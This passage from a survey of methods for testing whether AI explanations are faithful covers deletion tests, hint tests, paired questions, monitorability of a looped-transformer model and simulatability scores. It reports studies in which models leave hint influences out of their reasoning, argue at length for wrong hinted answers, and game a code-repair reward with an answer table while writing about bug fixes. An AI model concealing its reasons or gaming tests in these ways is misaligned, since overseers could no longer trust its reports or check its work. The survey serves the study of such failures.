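Song and colleagues then blurred the maps that various methods had produced for real photographs. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because a retrained model can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot fill in a large hole. On photographs of birds, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. This may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.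 *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, which could limit the drop in accuracy even when a method removes exactly the right pixels.

### When a language model already knows the answer

Deletion tests are even harder to interpret with text. Lyu and colleagues note that removing one pixel hardly changes a picture, but removing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless. Retraining a large language model for every test would also be far too expensive.

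A language model may be able to answer without the words that a tester deletes. Suppose a passage includes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a user asks for the capital, and the explanation highlights that sentence. The tester deletes it and the model still answers "Canberra". This doesn't settle whether the explanation is true. The model may never have used the sentence, which would make the explanation false, or it may have relied on the sentence when it was there and on stored knowledge only when it was missing, which would make the explanation true.

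Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models answered questions even though the input lacked the necessary information. Conversely, they warn that a model may refuse to answer when the altered text looks odd, and a tester could mistake the refusal for proof that the deleted words were important.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model and kept the input the same. A saliency map marks the pixels that a method scores highly. If it reflects what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a model trained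 on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. In both cases, the maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in a photograph without a trained model.

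The verdict on integrated gradients depends on how the tester compares the maps. If the comparison includes each pixel's sign, meaning whether it counted for or against the answer, the old and new maps stop being similar almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. If the tester ignores the sign, the maps remain similar, and the outline of a bird is still visible after much of the network has been randomized.

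Plain gradients therefore pass this check and fail ROAR. These results are compatible because the check shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass. Lyu and colleagues say that failing any check of this kind can show that a method is unfaithful, but passing cannot show that it is faithful.

Whether a method fails a test may also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight check on specially made images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the right object for a trained model and looked different for a random one.

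### Three choices behind the tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected. They consider tests that leave the model as it is and compare its outputs on different inputs, which excludes ROAR. Anyone who designs such a test has to choose which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these four:

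| Test | Inputs to compare with the original | Favourable response | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the highlighted part | The output falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The highlighted part alone | The output stays high | Single comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs with changes that the tester selects | The change matches the prediction from the scores | Average |
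| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | The output changes more for groups with higher scores | Correlation |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can disagree even though they look similar. Doubling a perfect set of scores makes the predictions wrong by a factor of two, so infidelity gets worse, but the correlation stays the same.

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict over a single decision. In their example, which has four features and three explanations, each test ranks a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on some oddity of the model.

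Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why tests of faithfulness disagree. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may fill in a shared but incomplete idea in different ways, or they may be measuring the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighting a word does not make one. A reader could take the highlight to mean that the model needed the word to reach its decision or that the word was enough for the decision. The shared idea of accuracy does not determine which reading to test, so the tester has to choose, preferably by considering what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse credit.

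### Are some tests simply bad?

The rival view is that some tests measure faithfulness poorly and researchers should repair or abandon them. Hooker and colleagues reject deletion without retraining for this reason, and Song and colleagues similarly argue that a better ROAR result doesn't prove that an explanation is more informative.

Each view seems right about different cases. Measurement error cannot explain the reversal over "Superb and never dull", because the numbers are the model's exact outputs and the two tests measure different things. But blurring an explanation does not make it more faithful in any sensible sense of the word. The fall to 0.5% accuracy in the ImageNet experiment is also hard to defend as a matter of definition, at least for someone who wants to know how much information the missing pixels held. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of what replaces a deleted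 feature may be a matter of definition or of measurement, depending on the setting.

They also assume that faithfulness concerns the model's outputs. Two sorting programs that produce the same lists by different steps would get identical results on every test in the table. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation should describe those steps won't be satisfied by these tests, whatever the inputs.

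### Grading the tests on models with known workings

Researchers can check whether a test measures faithfulness well by trying it on explanations they already know to be true or false. This is difficult because, as Lyu and colleagues remark, nobody would need the tests if they could generally tell which explanations were more faithful. So researchers build a known reason into the data or the model. In one design from Lyu and colleagues' survey, they shuffle the labels on film reviews, then change every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to point to them.

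Most such work grades explanation methods directly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this by comparing their output with reference explanations for images, time series and tables. Even with a right answer available, the comparison requires a measure of how close each explanation comes to it. The paper uses two measures, and only one depends on where in the image the scores fall.

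Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, graded the tests themselves, using explanations in words. They made two versions of a language model with different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, a model that takes her for a researcher and a model that takes her for a lawyer should both say no. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first model's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's. The grade of a test F, which the paper calls its diagnosticity, is

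D(F) = share of pairs in which F gives the faithful explanation the higher score

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven faithfulness tests on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps of reasoning. All seven often failed to beat the score of about 0.5 that a test would get by scoring explanations at random. Tests that score on a continuous scale did better than those that give a yes-or-no verdict, partly because the grading formula counts ties as failures and a yes-or-no test can give both explanations the same verdict.

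This is strong evidence for the "bad measurement" view, since each pair contains one explanation that is supposed to be true of the model and one that is supposed to be false. But it depends on the model having adopted the false beliefs. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new fact in the model's prompt instead of changing its weights, and they supplied the explanations themselves. A model that had been told Rihanna was a lawyer could still have reached its answer in some other way.

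Other researchers check the tests against each other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines whether training a model to do better on one test of its written reasoning also improves its results on others, without assuming that any of the tests is valid. Agreement would be encouraging, but tests can share a fault. For example, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later test designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems.

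Researchers can also compare tests with human judgements. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) did this for written reasoning and reports that the tests fail to detect unfaithful reasoning where the model's answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg would question using human judgements as the standard, because people cannot see what produced an answer either. The benchmark's documentation also contained an error. It swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on it would have reported the two sets of results the wrong way round.

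## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, users have much more to check than a few highlighted words. The text might record how the model reached its answer, or it might be a persuasive argument for an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers have mostly tested this by adding something known to influence the answer to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

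### The hint test

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Since only the cue has changed, it very probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the answer would mention it.

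Turpin and others introduced the test in 2023. In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then chose the option in that position more often, but their written reasoning contained other justifications and no mention of the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some hints were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. The rates for these hints were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning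 that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether further training would help. They rewarded Claude for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also reveal more in it. Claude mentioned cues more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

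Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, and in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One example is a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint.

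### The rate depends on the hint and on who counts

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young counted mentions of the hints in two ways. One method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the other, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

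| What the hint told the model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

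The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but by Claude Sonnet 4's count it gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer only about half the time. The models' ranking also depends on the method used. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first in the phrase search, with 98.9%, and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's count, with 68.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the models mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of mentions, and the model may have changed between the two experiments. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint's wording and what counted as a mention.

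Whether models mention a hint also depends on whether it helps. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly found that when a maths problem came with the correct answer, the rate at which models mentioned it was often below 10%, even though it made them more accurate. If the hint was an equation that led to the answer, they mentioned it more than 80% of the time. A correct hint may need no comment because it fits the rest of the working, while a wrong hint causes a conflict and an equation has to be worked out in writing. If so, a high rate for harmful hints is weak evidence that models mention the influences that helped them.

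Someone who sees only the final reply learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 open-weight models, examined 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the reply in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. In a simpler keyword count by Young, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies.

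*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model discloses the influence of a sentence inserted into its reasoning. The sentence is an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer that would normally include him, either because he was human and the model hates humans or because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. According to the title, the reasoning affects the answer but models don't disclose this, so asking a model afterwards is not a reliable way to find out whether its reasoning affected its answer.

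### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

A hint test shows only whether the written reasoning mentions one particular influence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, mostly from a model with 175 billion weights, and altered the chains in four ways.

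The experimenters cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model clearly used the new figure, since it calculated 6% and then chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options.

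The results varied greatly between tasks. In the table, a score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the cut or mistake came, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

| Task | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
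| Choosing the best ending for a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model would almost always have given the same answer without the reasoning. On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The logic questions show that an answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning hardly improves accuracy.

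Lanham and colleagues used the other two alterations to check for reasoning that the text did not express. A model might benefit from more computation before it answers, whatever it writes, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not improve over answering immediately. The model's choice of words might also have encoded hidden information, so they had another model paraphrase the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the model was using the ordinary meaning of the text.

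Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers also depended less on the reasoning when the model was larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because a model doesn't need the text when it can already answer the question. If so, as models improved, they would depend less on written reasoning for any given question, though they would still need it for harder ones. Anthropic made a similar point about its own hint test, whose questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning.

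Even if a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning, that does not prove the reasoning is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found evidence that unchanged answers and unfaithful reasoning occur in different cases. Answers stayed the same mostly when the model strongly favoured one answer from the start, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when its initial preference was weak.

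### Asking the question both ways round

Ordinary prompts don't contain planted hints such as a note from a Stanford professor, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?", using 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of cities. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

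In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable by itself, but a model that applied the first one consistently would have answered yes to the second question.

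A single contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no by at least five points across all questions of that type. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that preference. Suppose a model says yes to 60% of questions about whether one book is longer than another, although only half the correct answers are yes. A pair would count if the model gave nine right answers out of ten to the question whose correct answer was yes, and three out of ten to the other.

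| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
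| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

More reasoning did not always help Claude. With the smaller allowance of tokens (words or parts of words), it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no. OpenAI's reasoning models are not included because the company doesn't publish their reasoning.

These rates are far lower than the hint tests might suggest, but the two aren't comparable because a hint test counts omissions only among answers that an influence has already changed, while the paired test counts contradictions among all pairs. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because an ambiguous question could produce a contradiction without any fault in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous despite heavy filtering, which is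 higher than the total contradiction rate for most of the newer models.

Another possible explanation for the clear cases is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons from them faithfully. In 52% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, as when the model gave two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model selects facts to fit its answer, because it tends to cite the correct value for one question and a wrong one for the other. But they chose pairs with a large difference in accuracy, so some pattern like this was to be expected. Their better evidence is the 18% of pairs in which the model kept the facts but changed the argument, as with the river and the salt flat. They also found signs of the preference for yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began.

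A separate experiment used problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students. One problem was to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its text contained no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the experimenters showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. For all three developers in this experiment, models trained for reasoning took such shortcuts less often than models without that training.

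### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Failing to mention a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than a made-up examination. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, and they tried to show this with experiments. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, its reasoning didn't mention the hint. For the metadata and the squares, this was true of nearly all switched answers.

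They then ran other tests on the flagged cases. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of the flagged cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing any reasoning. For one of the models, the answer changed in at least half the cases where this test could be used.

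Their next argument concerns repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, another attempt at the same question might include it. Suppose that n attempts at a question end in the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. The chance of finding at least one mention among k of these attempts is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The published figure is the average over all questions. For the professor hint, it reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts in one model and stayed below 0.5 in the other two. For the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose in any of them. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor is incompleteness, while the other two hints may involve something closer to real unfaithfulness.

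Their last argument is that the reasoning can carry the effect of a hint without naming it. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the original reasoning and cₕ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. (This c is a text, not the count in the previous formula.) Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

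The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added to the question but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in p when the question stays the same but the new reasoning replaces the old. If p starts at 10% and rises to 30% with only the hint and 35% with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the professor.

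This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unmentioned hints prove the reasoning irrelevant, but it does much less to show that the reasoning is true. The argument that fish causes cancer would also have an indirect effect, because the hint produces the misleading argument and the argument makes the model more likely to choose fish. Replacing that argument with dots might well change the answer, so the argument could pass the dots test without mentioning the hint. The forgetting test is also lenient, because a whole chain of thought passes if any one step matters.

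The evidence from repeated sampling is even weaker. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A high score at 16 attempts is compatible with a model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time, and a user normally reads only one chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the scores for two of their kinds stayed flat. But those two could simply have a lower chance of being mentioned. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the score after 16 attempts would be only 1.6%, which looks flat on a graph.

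The language model that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words.

They are right that a hint test cannot distinguish a false account from a true but incomplete one, though the missing part may be exactly what a patient needs to know. Their reply also does not apply to the paired-question test, which checks for contradictions rather than omissions.

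### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build completeness into the definition of faithful reasoning. They picture information travelling from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, and count any direct route from P to A as a shortcut. Faithful reasoning then has to meet three conditions:

- It is *sufficient* if someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures the remaining uncertainty.
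- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction once the reasoning is known. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I measures the extra information.
- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The dots test checks only necessity. A hint that changes the answer while the reasoning stays the same is a failure of completeness.

To measure completeness and necessity without planting hints, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each position in the text. If gₜ is the sensitivity at position t, then

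direct share = sum of gₜ over the prompt / sum of gₜ over the whole text

reasoning share = sum of gₜ over the reasoning / sum of gₜ over the whole text

A low direct share and a high reasoning share are good signs. They checked these measures on two models that a hint test had already ranked. One model mentioned the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the measure of sufficiency gave the same ranking as the hint test, but another measure of necessity, based on hiding the reasoning when the model produces its answer, gave the opposite ranking. This is a modest check because it covers only two models, and it relies on the kind of hint test that Zaman and Srivastava criticise.

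Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training, which rewards correct answers, with four methods that weaken the direct route from prompt to answer. In the most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All four new methods made the model mention it much more often. However, any appearance of the guessed number in the reasoning counted as a mention, so a reader might see the number without learning where it came from.

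The code-repair experiment is easier to interpret. The model had to fix a faulty program and received a reward if the result passed a set of visible tests. It soon learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected answers, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model wrote about fixing bugs in its reasoning and almost never revealed the table. With CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, the model still cheated, but the table often appeared in its reasoning, where a reader could see it.

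In a third experiment, the models were trained on ordinary maths problems and given misleading hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient did not make the models less likely to follow the hints, but when they followed one, they mentioned it in their reasoning about 90% of the time by the looser of two counts. With ordinary training, mentions became rarer as training went on. This suggests the effect isn't limited to the shortcuts in the training data. The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the methods would work on leading models.

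The three conditions also have a gap, because they concern the route that information takes and not whether the text describes that route truthfully. A long argument for fish tells the reader what the answer will be, may leave nothing for the hint to add, and would lead to another answer if someone rewrote it. It could therefore meet all three conditions without mentioning the hint.

### Reasoning outside the text

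All these tests assume that a model has to write down much of its reasoning. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why that has generally been true. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, a limit researchers call its depth. To solve a problem that needs more, it writes an intermediate result and reads it back in the next step. If a model could do more in each step, it would need to write less.

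In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which the same layers of the network process the data several times before the model produces its next word. This makes a model cheaper to run for a given level of performance, but part of its reasoning never appears as words.

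Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in a single step. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. Several critics Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

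If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out long chains of reasoning. But the figure is less reassuring about simple influences, such as a professor's suggestion. Adopting the suggestion takes very little computation, and ordinary models already do it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Greater depth would let a model do more complicated reasoning without writing it out.

OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It differs from faithfulness because an incomplete text may still reveal what a reader is looking for. OpenAI also reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning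 inside ordinary-looking text, a possibility that Lanham and colleagues tested by paraphrasing.

The models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the decrease is due to recurrent depth. Pachocki had said he expected reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons other than changes in architecture.

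## Do a model's explanations help predict what it will do?

A reader who knows why a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient should be able to guess its diagnosis for a similar patient. If the explanation doesn't improve the guess, the reader has learned little from it about how the model decides. Researchers use this test to measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, particularly with the help of an explanation. The test needs no planted hint, and both false reasons and omissions count against an explanation.

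### From human observers to language models

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods, including LIME, helped people predict a model's outputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes the study's two tests. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's outputs for new examples without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. The only two clear benefits came from LIME on tabular data and from a method based on prototypes, or typical cases, in counterfactual simulation. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

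In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual design to explanations written by language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. They measured precision, the share of such follow-up questions on which the model's answer matches the reader's expectation. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no.

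On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02). But precision alone does not measure how much an explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed many of the answers without the explanation.

### Normalized simulatability gain

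Mayne and colleagues therefore had their observers predict twice, in these steps:

1. A model answers a question about one case, such as a patient, and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters choose a second case that differs slightly from the first.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.
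5. The experimenters compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

Their score, normalized simulatability gain or NSG, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the predictor has gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the NSG is 6/20, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions worse.

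Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. For six of them, the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The results are averages over five predictor models.

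Every model's explanations helped predict what it would do. The lowest NSG was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, and the highest was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger models had higher NSG within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

The experimenters then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Claude on her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had a higher degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2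 now predicted she would stay, while Claude still predicted she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other's. Mayne and colleagues think models have some private knowledge of how they decide, but this is disputed.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That description may be too strong for some of them, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

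The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continued ahead, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

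Anyone relying on its stated principle would have expected the opposite, and the explanation didn't mention sex, the only thing that had changed. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. When she was instead described as Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, though the case doesn't show which of them affected the prediction. The case was not typical of the income data, where misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation differed between the two cases, but about equally common whether or not race, sex or age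 differed.

### Why hint tests may stop working

Mayne and colleagues also argue that the older tests of faithfulness have a "vanishing signal problem". These tests work only when the model makes a mistake, such as falling for a hint or contradicting itself. Better models make these mistakes less often, so the tests have fewer cases to examine even if the explanations are no more faithful than before. NSG works without mistakes, because even a perfect diagnostic model would give different answers for different patients, and an observer could still check whether its explanations make those differences predictable.

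There is some evidence that the hint test is becoming harder to use. A common form of the test counts only cases where the model's answer is wrong. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) could not use this form with Qwen3.5-397B because the model rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to the exam questions they used. The problem is not yet universal, since Young's hints still changed thousands of answers in 2026.

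### Can an explanation help without being faithful?

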